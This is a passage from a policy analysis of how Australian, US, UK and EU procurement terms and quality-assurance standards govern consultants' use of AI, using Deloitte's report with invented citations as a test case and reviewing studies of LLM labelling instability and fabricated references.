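The new request for quotes, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 5* (2025), requires the agency to either consent to AI or exclude it. If the agency consents, each firm must state whether it will use AI. A firm that plans to use it must name each system and state its purpose, how much of the work it will do, which government data will go into it and who will oversee it. The agency can then include the risks of the firm's AI use in its criteria for choosing a supplier.

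If the agency accepts the plan, the order puts these duties on the firm:

- Use AI only for the purposes, and to the extent, that the agency has approved.
- Check AI output to ensure that it is accurate and reliable.
- Keep detailed records of the AI systems, how far the firm used them, the data they handled and the other systems they interacted with, and hand these over promptly if the agency asks.
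- Keep banned systems out of the work and the supply chain. The template bans DeepSeek's products, and agencies can add others.
- Take full responsibility for the work, whatever part AI played in it.

If the agency refuses consent, or the firm declares that it won't use AI, the order forbids AI altogether.

The limit on approved uses is the strongest of these terms because it covers purposes as well as tools. A firm with approval to analyse code in ChatGPT breaches the contract if it also uses ChatGPT to fill in footnotes. The protection depends on what the agency writes in the order. The template's examples include "Copilot" as a system and "drafting support" as a purpose, and an order with only those entries would permit almost any drafting task in Copilot, including filling in footnotes.

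The duty to check output is vaguer, because Finance does not define the check, require an independent reviewer or ask for proof that the check took place. The duty to keep records does not expressly cover the prompts staff typed or the names of those who reviewed the answers. An agency that wants this evidence should ask for it in the order.

The firm must also tell the agency immediately if it discovers that someone used a banned system, but the AI terms don't require the same for an unapproved system or for errors that AI caused. For example, a firm would have to report at once that it had used DeepSeek to tidy a bibliography, but if it used an unapproved American chatbot that made up half the entries, it could wait until the agency asked for the records.

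The terms provide for disclosure to the buyer but not to the public or the people affected. Agencies "must" choose one of the two options on AI, but both templates begin by stating that agencies need not use the template. Finance's user guide says they should use it.

The *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, published in November 2025, also promised clear expectations for outside providers that use AI. Such expectations become enforceable against a consultant through the order.

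### American terms that protect data

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget govern how US agencies buy AI. M-25-22, issued in April 2025 alongside the rules on high-impact uses, covers AI systems and services in general. M-26-04, from December 2025, adds requirements for language models, which must follow what the Trump administration calls "unbiased AI principles". Both exempt AI that a contractor uses incidentally, meaning by choice and not because the contract requires it. M-25-22 does tell agencies to consider whether a particular contract should make the supplier disclose its use of AI, so an official worried about a consultant's methods can ask about them but isn't required to.

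The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, came close to requiring much more. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have made contractors disclose all the AI they used in performing a contract, so a consultant who used a chatbot to complete citations would have had to tell the buyer. *AI for GSA Contractors*, an alert by the law firm Jenner & Block, confirms that the draft covered AI used in the work as well as AI supplied to the government.

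After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. It applied only where a language model would process government data and, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, exempted AI embedded in common commercial products. The draft was still demanding for the contracts it covered. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that its duties would pass down the supply chain to model developers and others who might have no contract with the government.

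GSA settled the clause's wording at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, it does not cover tools that a contractor uses internally and that the government neither receives nor has access to. Between March and October, GSA went from requiring contractors to disclose every AI tool they used to usually not requiring consultants to disclose how they wrote a report.

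The change has some justification, because GSA wrote the clause to protect government data. A rule about data leaks is a poor way to find invented footnotes, which a consultant can produce without leaking anything. But the two memoranda leave the same gap, so disclosure of a consultant's AI use depends on whether an individual official asks.

Where the clause applies, some of its terms are stricter than Australia's. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model's output materially more biased or less truthful. It must also make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy. The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

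The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its usual acquisition regulation before completing a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main set of standing contracts on 6 November. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. The rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment, has no date yet.

### Bids in Britain and AI systems in the EU

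Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017 (PPN 017), from 2025, applies to central government and suggests questions that buyers can ask bidders. A buyer can ask, for information only, whether a firm used AI to write its tender. It can also ask whether the firm checked the result for accuracy and whether it will use AI in the service it delivers.

A false claim introduced by AI in a bid may lead the government to choose the wrong supplier, while one in the finished report may lead it to change a benefit. The question about delivery is the one that matters for welfare analysis, but bidders answer it before the work begins. Unless the contract requires them to update their answer, they have no duty under the note to disclose a tool they start using later.

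The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are more thorough, and the Australian drafters consulted them. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. A supplier that signs the full version must, among other things, manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A benefits agency buying a system to score claimants would have good reason to use these clauses. However, they are voluntary, and they were written for the purchase of AI systems, not for hiring a consultant who uses a chatbot to write a report.

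A government that expects a professional body to discipline a firm should also check which legal entity is signing the contract. The complaint about Deloitte's staffing plan in Newfoundland and Labrador failed on this point. Australia's order addresses a related problem by making the supplier responsible for AI used anywhere in its supply chain, including by subcontractors.

### Suppliers' objections

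Most of the public objections come from the American consultation. GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software, wanted the draft withdrawn.

The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents federal contractors, objected to the cost of complying with the June draft and asked GSA to phase it in and reduce the burden. It also considered the duties that the draft would pass down to developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). Anyone can download such a model, and its developer may not know that a contractor is using it. GSA conceded some of this by applying the passed-down duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, and by capping a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause at 25% of the order. A spokesperson told Will that the changes would reduce duplicated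 compliance work.

Australia's Department of Finance warns agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. This is a good argument against routine bans but a weak one against disclosure, because a firm that knows which tools it will use can describe them in a five-row table in an afternoon. Detailed records take more work, and this may burden small firms most, because departments must normally offer panel work worth less than A$125,000 only to small and medium-sized businesses. An agency could reasonably accept less detailed records for a staff survey than for a review of penalty rules.

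Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a firm's prompts and in-house tools may reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. GSA's June draft included a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Australian panel lets firms mark information as confidential. By default, it also lets them keep working papers that the law or professional standards require them to retain, although the government can audit those papers. A firm might argue that its AI logs are working papers. The order's duty to hand over AI records probably overrides that default, but an agency can avoid the argument by saying so in the order. In any case, a firm can tell the buyer that a chatbot completed the footnotes without revealing how the chatbot works.

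The hardest problem for drafters is AI built into ordinary software. Word processors, search engines and email programs increasingly include AI features, and staff may use them without thinking of them as AI. Finance's order defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate output such as content or predictions. Read literally, an order that forbids AI would stop a consultant from accepting a suggested sentence in an email or reading the summary above search results. Nobody is likely to enforce that, and people may stop taking a ban seriously if everyone breaks it in small ways.

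Exempting everyday software would solve the problem for suppliers but not protect buyers, because an AI assistant in a word processor can invent a reference as easily as a separate chatbot can. GSA's final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but only when the government buys them. For consultants, a rule based on how AI is used may work better than one based on the product. An order could exempt spelling and grammar suggestions but require disclosure whenever AI finds or completes a source, summarises evidence, analyses data or code, or drafts a finding.

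Other objections concerned the political content of the American terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others about the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models. GSA removed most references to the principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted the need to test for bias but objected that contractors could not know what that phrase meant. A duty to confirm that every cited source exists is easier for suppliers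 to understand.

### Would these terms have caught Deloitte's errors?

Deloitte's review of the Targeted Compliance Framework is a useful test of these terms because the facts are well documented. DEWR had approved an AI tool for the code analysis but had not approved the later use of ChatGPT and MyAssist on the citations and a case summary.

If DEWR had used the panel's current AI terms, the order would have listed the code tool and its purpose. Using AI on the citations would then have been a breach, whether or not it produced errors. That might have made the team ask for approval. But Deloitte's own policy already required the team to tell the client, and the team broke that policy. A contractual duty is a stronger incentive because the firm's fee may depend on it. It would probably have helped somewhat, but only if the people formatting footnotes at the end of the project knew what the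 order allowed.

The duty to keep records would have made more difference to what DEWR learned. When the Australian Financial Review asked about nonexistent books, DEWR could have demanded a list of every AI system used in the review instead of waiting for Deloitte's letter to Finance, and Deloitte would have had to supply it promptly. The order would also have entitled DEWR to ask for the records when the final report arrived, before publishing it or making the last payment, although nothing in the terms would have prompted DEWR to ask.

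DEWR would also have had a stronger claim for a refund, because the unapproved use of AI would have breached the contract as well as Deloitte's own policy. But DEWR might not have recovered more money. The order sets no fixed penalty for unapproved AI, and its express right to terminate immediately applies only to banned systems. DEWR would still have had to show a loss from the breach, which is difficult when it accepts that the recommendations have not changed.

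An order that excluded AI would have ruled out the citation work, but also the code analysis that DEWR had considered and approved. Deloitte would have had to trace thousands of lines of tangled code by other means, probably at a higher price. A reference check could have caught the citation errors without ruling out the code analysis.

GSA's March draft is the only American text that would clearly have required Deloitte to disclose the citation work. Under the June draft, that duty would have depended on whether unfinished footnotes and a summary of a public judgment counted as government data. The final clause would normally exclude MyAssist as an internal tool. The clause could apply to the code tool, which DEWR licensed and hosted, but it would mainly protect DEWR's data, not test whether the tool had interpreted the rules correctly.

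| Terms | Approved code-analysis tool | AI used on the citations | Consequence for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian panel agreement without AI terms | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty | Must correct errors; general remedies apply |
| Australian model clauses or panel order with AI consent | Disclosed and approved | Forbidden without approval; revealed if DEWR requests the records | General remedies, with a clearer breach |
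| Australian panel order without AI consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | General remedies, with a clearer breach |
| US memoranda | Covered if the agency buys the tool | Exempt as incidental use | None for the citation work |
| GSA clause, March 2026 draft | Disclosed | Disclosed | Breach if the supplier hides it |
| GSA clause in force | Covered if the agency buys the tool | Exempt unless the contracting officer includes it | None in the usual case |
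| UK PPN 017 | Disclosed if the buyer asks and the bidder already plans to use it | Missed, because the use began after the bid | None for a tool adopted later |
| EU model clauses | Could govern purchase of the tool | Not covered | None for the citation work |

None of these terms would have made anyone at DEWR open the sources before paying. The department had enough staff to do so, as they showed by going through the references one by one after the newspaper's questions. DEWR could have tied the last instalment to a list giving each reference's link or catalogue entry, the passage relied on and the name of the person who had read it. Deloitte could not have honestly completed such a list for a book that did not exist. The condition would have worked even if DEWR had never heard of MyAssist, and it would also have caught references that an analyst had invented without AI.

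DEWR could have set a similar condition for the code analysis. It could have selected a sample of penalty rules, had a lawyer and a programmer compare each one with the Act, and withheld payment until Deloitte had explained any differences between their findings and the tool's account. The panel's duty to check output allows such a test but does not require it, so the buyer has to specify it in the order.

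## Quality rules for official analysis, whether or not AI is used

A department can use existing standards instead of inventing checks like these for each order. Britain and the United States had general rules on checking official analysis long before ChatGPT, and accountants have standards for reports that offer assurance. These rules mostly apply however the author produced the work, so they could cover a consultant's report that falls outside most AI rules.

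### The rail franchise behind Britain's Aqua Book

On 3 October 2012 Britain's transport secretary cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line because of significant technical flaws in the process, according to the Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry*. To protect itself in case the winning firm became insolvent, the department could require the firm's parent company to provide a loan. To set the size of the loan, officials needed to know how far ticket revenue would fall in a weak economy.

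That depended on an elasticity, the percentage by which revenue changes when GDP changes by 1%. The Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report Appendices* show three values: 1.8 in the risk-adjusted bids, 1.4 in the department's GDP Resilience Model and 1.25 in the franchise agreement. If GDP fell 5% short of the forecast, revenue would fall by about 9% with an elasticity of 1.8 and 7% with 1.4. The 1.25 was related to the 1.4, so the values were not all meant to match, but anyone who carried a figure from one step to the next had to allow for the difference.

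Officials then departed from the models. Mondaq's *InterCity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* explains that the loans they required from the two leading bidders, First and Virgin, did not match the department's calculations and reflected its view of how much capital was appropriate. The bidders could not reliably predict the size of these loans because the department had not shown them the models. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found inadequate quality assurance, unclear roles and stretched resources.

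The heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked the models behind their policies. His *Review of quality assurance* followed in March 2013. Its first recommendation, quoted in ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector*, was that every business-critical model should have appropriate checks of its inputs, methodology and outputs. The Government Actuary's Department reported in *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* that practice varied between departments. HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015) gave officials general guidance on producing and checking analysis.

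### Who checks, and how much

The first edition of *The AQuA Book* had three roles: the commissioner, who asks for the analysis, the analyst, who does it, and the assurer, who checks it. The current edition (Government Analysis Function, 2025) adds an approver, who scrutinises the work of the analyst and assurer and signs it off. One person can hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst can never also be the assurer.

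The amount of checking an analysis needs depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. Analysts can seldom reduce the damage, so they add checks to make an error less likely. A review by one suitable expert may be enough for a simple calculation, but complex and risky work may need external peer review or an audit. Analysis also needs more checking if it uses new methods or significantly affects the public. It needs less if it is only one part of a broad evidence base, so officials who can describe a consultant's report as one input among many have a reason to check it lightly.

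The Government Analysis Function also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the analysis meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it is right for its purpose. Australian officials verified their penalty code when they tested it against its business rules. An assurer following the British guidance should also have asked whether those rules matched the law.

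The UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010* applies to analysis carried out "within or on behalf of government", so it covers outside suppliers too. The commissioning department remains accountable, but a supplier can fill the roles of analyst, assurer and approver. The formal check may therefore come from another employee of the same firm, who is independent of the analyst but not of the supplier. A department that wants more independence has to decide that the stakes justify an outside assurer.

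Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models every year, with exceptions for matters such as national security and commercial interests. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found no public information about 45 of the 75 such models it sampled.

### What the Aqua Book asks of AI

The current edition treats AI as a "black box", a model whose inner workings people cannot see or easily understand. Because the assurer cannot follow every step, the Government Analysis Function puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having experts validate the output. Before the work starts, the commissioner and analyst should discuss whether such a model is appropriate. The analyst should plan how to test it, for instance by comparing a generative model's answers with known correct ones. The approver must confirm that someone has dealt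 with the risks.

The guidance on AI suits a language model that reads the code of a benefits system, because experts can check the model's answers on a sample of rules. It suits a chatbot that completes footnotes much less well. It assumes that the analyst has chosen a model to produce the analysis, so an assurer may not think to apply it to a tool that someone used at the last minute to tidy the references.

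Analysts could still catch those references while carrying out more general duties. They have to document their work, and someone must make a proportionate check that the final report accurately reflects the results. But the guidance does not require the assurer to open every cited source. It is also written for officials, many of its recommendations are "comply or explain", and it offers no remedy to a person who loses a benefit because nobody followed it.

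### When American agencies need peer review

In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2000 and OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) require federal agencies to review information before they release it to the public. Affected people can ask for a correction and appeal if the agency refuses. The rules don't cover a consultant's report that stays inside the agency, however much officials rely on it.

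Higher standards apply to "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a 2019 memorandum by Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director, treats information as influential when it is "a principal basis" for a federal decision. This means that officials would find it hard to reach the same decision without the information, or that the decision would lose its scientific, financial or statistical support. Vought used the phrase again in M-25-21, the 2025 memorandum on high-impact AI, but without this explanation.

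A footnote in the 2019 memorandum extends the guidelines to any form of AI used to create information that the government disseminates, so American agencies have had a quality rule for published AI-assisted analysis since before ChatGPT existed. If the analysis is influential, agencies must also describe the data and methods well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce it. For machine learning, that includes the parameters and assumptions. For a language model, it would presumably mean recording the prompts and the model version, though a second run might still give a different answer.

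Influential scientific information also needs peer review before release. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued in December 2004, requires reviewers who have the necessary expertise and took no part in producing the work. The agency publishes the reviewers' names, employers, instructions and report, along with any response it makes.

Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" assessments. An assessment falls in this category if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. Scientists from the sponsoring agency generally cannot review these assessments, and the agency must reply to the reviewers in writing. An assessment that relied on a language model to interpret penalty rules might qualify because it is novel, even if little money were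 at stake.

Much welfare analysis still falls outside OMB's peer review bulletin. The bulletin exempts actuarial and financial information, as well as information released in individual adjudications or in connection with routine rules that materially change entitlements. It covers a consultant's study only if the agency disseminates the study as a basis for its own position. The code analysis might count as technical information related to engineering, but the legal reading of the Act probably would not count as science. The agency makes most of these judgements, its head can waive peer review for a compelling reason, and the bulletin creates no rights enforceable in court.

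### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on science in May 2025, the same month his administration published its error-ridden report on children's health. The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to publish the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information, subject to limits such as privacy. It also directs them to hold contractors to the same rules as employees, as far as practicable. This would help an outsider test a consultant's code analysis.

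But agencies need not disclose risk models used to guide enforcement or select its targets. A benefits agency could use this exception to keep a fraud score secret. The order also forbids scientific misconduct, which includes making up data or results but excludes honest error. An official who copied an invented study from a chatbot without knowing it was false could plausibly claim honest error.

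The White House science office then issued guidance for agencies (OSTP, 2025). It set out the order's nine principles, including reproducibility and unbiased peer review. It also encouraged agencies to use AI to comply with them, for example to detect bias among reviewers, but did not explain how to check the tools' output. Agencies must report on their progress every year. The Environmental Protection Agency published its first report on 29 January 2026 (EPA, 2026), five months after the deadline.

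Barbati-Dajches (2026) argued in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* that the order had weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently. One provision gives this argument some support, because under it a senior appointee, rather than an independent scientific body, directs each agency's process for handling alleged violations.

The older rules remain the basis for corrections, and OMB listed no new memorandum on information quality or peer review between January 2025 and late June 2026. Congress may force an update, as the House passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 24 February 2026. The bill would require agencies to put the critical facts and supporting citations behind their rules and guidance on the public record, according to congress.wiki's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which shows no progress after that month.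 This would make it easier for outsiders to look up the citations, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone does.

### What accountants mean by assurance

Accountants use the word "assurance" more strictly than governments do. The main international standard for subjects other than past financial statements is ISAE 3000, and Australia has its own version, ASAE 3000. A practitioner who follows either standard gathers evidence, measures the subject against stated criteria and gives a conclusion to the people who will rely on it. For a benefits system, the criteria could be the sections of the Act that govern penalties.

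The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as that the coded rules comply with the Act in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk and states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to her attention to make her believe that the rules do not comply. Neither level is a guarantee, but the reader knows what the firm tested, which criteria it used and how confident it claims to be. At both levels, the practitioner must be independent of the organisation whose system she examines and must document her work.

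A firm that calls its work an "assurance review" without adopting such a standard is bound only by its contract and the ordinary duties of care and honesty. It may have tested every rule or only five. Deloitte's Statement of Assurance, which disclaimed the Australian standards, is an example. The disclaimer was accurate, but a minister or journalist is more likely to remember the title. To avoid this confusion, the international framework behind ISAE 3000 warns practitioners not to use the word "assurance" inappropriately in other reports.

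Advisory work is useful because a consultant can recommend repairs and study a system too disorderly to support a clean opinion, as the Australian system probably was. A buyer should state in the order whether the work is advice or assurance and, if it is assurance, name the standard, the level of assurance and the criteria.

A review under ISAE 3000 would not necessarily expose false footnotes, because its conclusion is about the benefits system, not the bibliography. The standard also contains no general duty to tell readers about the use of AI. The profession has started to address AI separately. Britain's audit regulator has published guidance for auditors on the risks of generative AI and of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy (FRC, 2026).

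### One report under three sets of rules

Suppose a consultant reports that the penalty rules coded into a benefits system match the law. The consultant used a language model to read the code and complete the footnotes. The department publishes the report and relies on it in deciding to keep the system running.

| | Aqua Book | US rules, if the report counts as influential scientific information | ISAE 3000, if the firm adopts it |
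|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An assurer separate from the analyst, possibly from the same firm | Experts who took no part in the work; for highly influential assessments, generally nobody from the sponsoring agency | A practitioner independent of the department examines the system |
| Code analysis | Verify it, validate it and test the AI output with experts | Review the methods and conclusions; publish enough to reproduce them | Gather enough evidence to support a conclusion against the Act |
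| Cited sources | Document sources; no explicit duty to open each one | Information must be accurate; no explicit duty to open each source | Check evidence that supports the conclusion |
| Use of AI | Plan tests and have the approver confirm that someone has dealt with the risks | Describe the method, as for other influential analysis | No general duty to disclose it to readers |
| Publication | Yearly list of business-critical models, with exceptions | Peer review report, reviewers' names and any agency response | Depends on the engagement |

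The Aqua Book would apply most easily, because it covers all analysis for government, with no threshold to meet. The American rules would make the review itself public, but only if the agency accepted that the report was both scientific and influential. ISAE 3000 would commit the firm to a conclusion that readers could hold it to, but only if someone had paid for one.

### Do these rules make AI rules unnecessary?

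There is a good case for applying the same quality rules whether or not AI is used. The rail franchise and Robodebt both failed without AI, so a rule triggered by AI would have covered neither. A competent assurer could have questioned Robodebt's averaging of income whether a clerk, a formula or a chatbot had proposed it. Under general rules, a false reference is unacceptable, and officials do not have to argue about whether a word processor's writing assistant counts as AI.

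OMB describes peer reviewers as judging the research design, the data, the methods and whether the conclusions follow. The weakness is that reviewers normally assume the author has read the works in the footnotes. People do cite works they have not read, but they have usually copied the reference from somewhere, so the work exists. Before language models, inventing a book with a plausible title, publisher and page range took deliberate dishonesty. Now an honest analyst can end up citing an invented book after asking a chatbot to finish a footnote, and the reference looks as careful as a real one.

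Under the Aqua Book, analysts should record who made each assumption and why, so that an assurer can question it. If a language model treated two conflicting pieces of code as one lawful rule, the analyst may not know there was an assumption to record. She can ask the model to explain its answer, but it may produce a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached that answer.

Checking in proportion to risk can make this worse. References look like a low-risk part of a report, so an assurer with two days will spend them checking the calculations. That was reasonable when the likely error in a reference was a wrong year. An assurer who knows that a chatbot completed the reference list has reason to open the sources, and one who knows that a model read the code has reason to read some of it herself. She can adjust her checks only if the analyst tells her where AI did the work,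 and none of the three sets of rules clearly requires that for every use.

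## How reliable AI-produced analysis is when measured

An assurer who knows where AI did the work must still decide how much of it to check, which depends on how often such work is wrong. Deloitte's report and the similar cases don't show how often, because each became public only after somebody noticed an error. Researchers get closer to a rate by choosing a task in advance, giving it to a model and comparing every answer with one they trust. Their results are specific to the model, task and instructions they used.

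Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran such a test on a routine analysis task, sorting text by topic. She used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed, but government work depended on it as recently as 2025 through Deloitte's tools.

### Eight ways to sort the same questions

Yorke tested GPT-4o on 1,200 questions that members of parliament put to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders at the Comparative Agendas Project, an academic database, had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke counted GPT-4o's label as correct if it matched theirs. A department might sort complaints or consultation responses in the same way.

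A competent analyst could have picked any of her eight setups. The default gave the model a description of each topic, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples. Of the seven variations, one left out the examples, another named the historical period, and another asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

She first ran the unchanged default setup five times, at the setting meant to make answers least random. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. An auditor who repeats a supplier's analysis should therefore expect small differences even if the supplier did everything it described.

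Yorke then compared the eight setups. Their accuracy was almost the same, from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But two setups can both be right 70% of the time and be wrong about different questions. Of the 1,199 questions with a full set of answers, 291 (24.3%) received different labels from different setups. Her counts divide the questions into four groups:

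| Labels from the eight setups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All matched the human coders | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some matched the human coders | 215 | 17.9% |
| None matched, and the setups disagreed with one another | 76 | 6.3% |
| None matched, and all eight gave the same label | 191 | 15.9% |

For each of the 191 questions in the last row, all eight setups gave the same answer, and that answer contradicted the human coding. Checking the model by running it again and comparing the answers would therefore not flag these questions. All eight setups used GPT-4o and presumably shared its tendencies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between eight people who worked separately.

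The human coders may have put some of these questions in the wrong category, or there may have been no single right category. In 2006, for example, an MP asked about a local refuge that was running out of money. The refuge was for women facing violence from their partners, and the coders filed the question under Law and Crime. Five setups gave the same category, and three gave Social Welfare, which is also reasonable.

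Yorke then dropped the 291 disputed questions, as an analyst might do to "clean" the data. The default setup had matched the human coders on 69.6% of all the questions, and it matched them on 717 (79.0%) of the 908 that remained. Accuracy rose, although no label had changed, because the model had matched the coders on only about 40% of the questions she dropped. A supplier could truthfully report the higher figure and still mislead a buyer who did not know about the exclusions. The exclusions also removed half of the questions on public lands, so the smaller set no longer represented what MPs had asked.

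### A review rule that can flag almost nothing

Many plans for human review send only the model's uncertain answers to a person. Yorke tested this idea using the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next fragment of text. She flagged an answer if no valid topic code had a probability of at least 0.99 at a chosen point in the output.

With the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, which was better than the average for all answers in that setup. When the model reasoned step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as the 68.5% for all its answers. Across the eight setups, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In a batch of 10,000 documents, staff would have between 90 and 4,100 to read, depending on the setup.

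Part of this gap has a technical cause. If the model reasons first, the program may read the probability before the model has reached its final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. Yorke's result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a department could easily build the same flaw into its own system, and nobody could detect it from the wording of a policy that "staff review uncertain cases".

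Whether this matters depends on how the results are used. The same five topics were the most common under every setup, so a minister who wanted to know roughly what MPs cared about would have got a sound answer. Which topic came first was less certain, because International Affairs overtook Government Operations under three setups. Results were worst for small topics. The eight setups gave 60 questions on public lands a total of 480 labels, and 440 of those disagreed with the human coding. If officials used such counts to decide where to send money, the smallest groups of complaints would be the most likely to be missed.

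The experiment covers one task and one model. Yorke originally ran 17 setups but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and could analyse only eight. She also ran the unchanged repeats five months after the main experiment. OpenAI may have altered the model in between, which could explain some of the apparent differences between setups. A current model would probably match the human coders more often, but dropping disputed cases would still have an effect as long as the model did worse on those cases than on the others.

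There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond GPT-4o. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 14 models with human experts on humanitarian data. Models with similar overall scores had different weaknesses, and 11 of the 14 had difficulty with the theme of income, which would matter a good deal to a benefits agency.

### What official documents ask testers to report

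Yorke also examined whether 37 documents, 19 from British public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, asked for checks that would reveal these problems. She used AI to help code the passages and compared every entry with the source herself, but no second person coded the passages independently. Her review covers only what the documents ask for and did not examine what agencies do.

Under both groups of documents, organisations should test AI output and have people oversee it, but can mostly choose their own measure and pass mark. One British testing framework gives an illustrative pass mark of more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but does not specify how much disagreement is too much. The EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems without naming a statistic for repeated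 runs. None of the passages Yorke cites specifically addresses how dropping disputed cases inflates measured accuracy.

Some freedom is sensible, because an 80% pass mark might suit a tool that sorts letters by subject and would be alarming in one that interprets penalty rules. Yorke accepts this and asks organisations to justify their choices in a short assurance record. It would contain:

- the intended use, and why errors or changing answers would matter for it
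- the model version and setup that the organisation tested
- the cases it used for the test, and any it excluded
- overall results, together with individual answers that changed, errors shared by all setups and any effect on the conclusions
- the rule for sending outputs to human review, who is responsible for the assessment and what would trigger further action

The organisation would also list what it had not tested. Yorke has not tried the record out, so nobody knows whether it would improve decisions. The record would at least have given DEWR some questions to ask about the code analysis. Deloitte would have had to state how many coded rules a person had compared with the Act, or admit that nobody had compared any.

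### How often models invent references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the task Deloitte's staff gave their chatbots. The researchers took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each and asked each model to supply it in full. The models came from eight developers and ranged from early 2023 releases to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. None could search the web. The researchers then searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models supplied.

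Overall, 55.4% of the answers were fabricated, but that average includes some small and old models. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Among the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. A refusal is much better than a fabricated reference for someone finishing a bibliography, because it leaves a visible gap.

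Models sometimes gave wrong details for real papers. GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its answers, but listed the correct authors in only 29.8% of those. Typically, a model gave the correct first author and invented the others. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its answers. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they did.

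These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt demanded a complete reference and the models could not look one up. The rate also depends on the subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders. Australian welfare law is a small field, so its rate may well be closer to that for the less familiar disorders. The same paper quotes an earlier finding of 18% for GPT-4. That study set a different task from the one that found 35.3%, so the two figures don't show that newer models have become worse.

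Web access lowers the fabrication rate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web links in answers from ten models and agents that could search, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It classed a link as fabricated if the link was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of links were fabricated, depending on the system. The highest rate came from a "deep research" agent, ayype of product that searches repeatedly and writes a long report, and that a consultant might use.

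The same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a small program that tests links. The models could replace failed links before finishing their answers, and fewer than 1% of the final links were dead. Any supplier could afford this check. Like DEWR's check of Deloitte's draft, it does not verify a cited book that has no link, or catch a working link that leads to the wrong page.

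### Checking ten references out of 150

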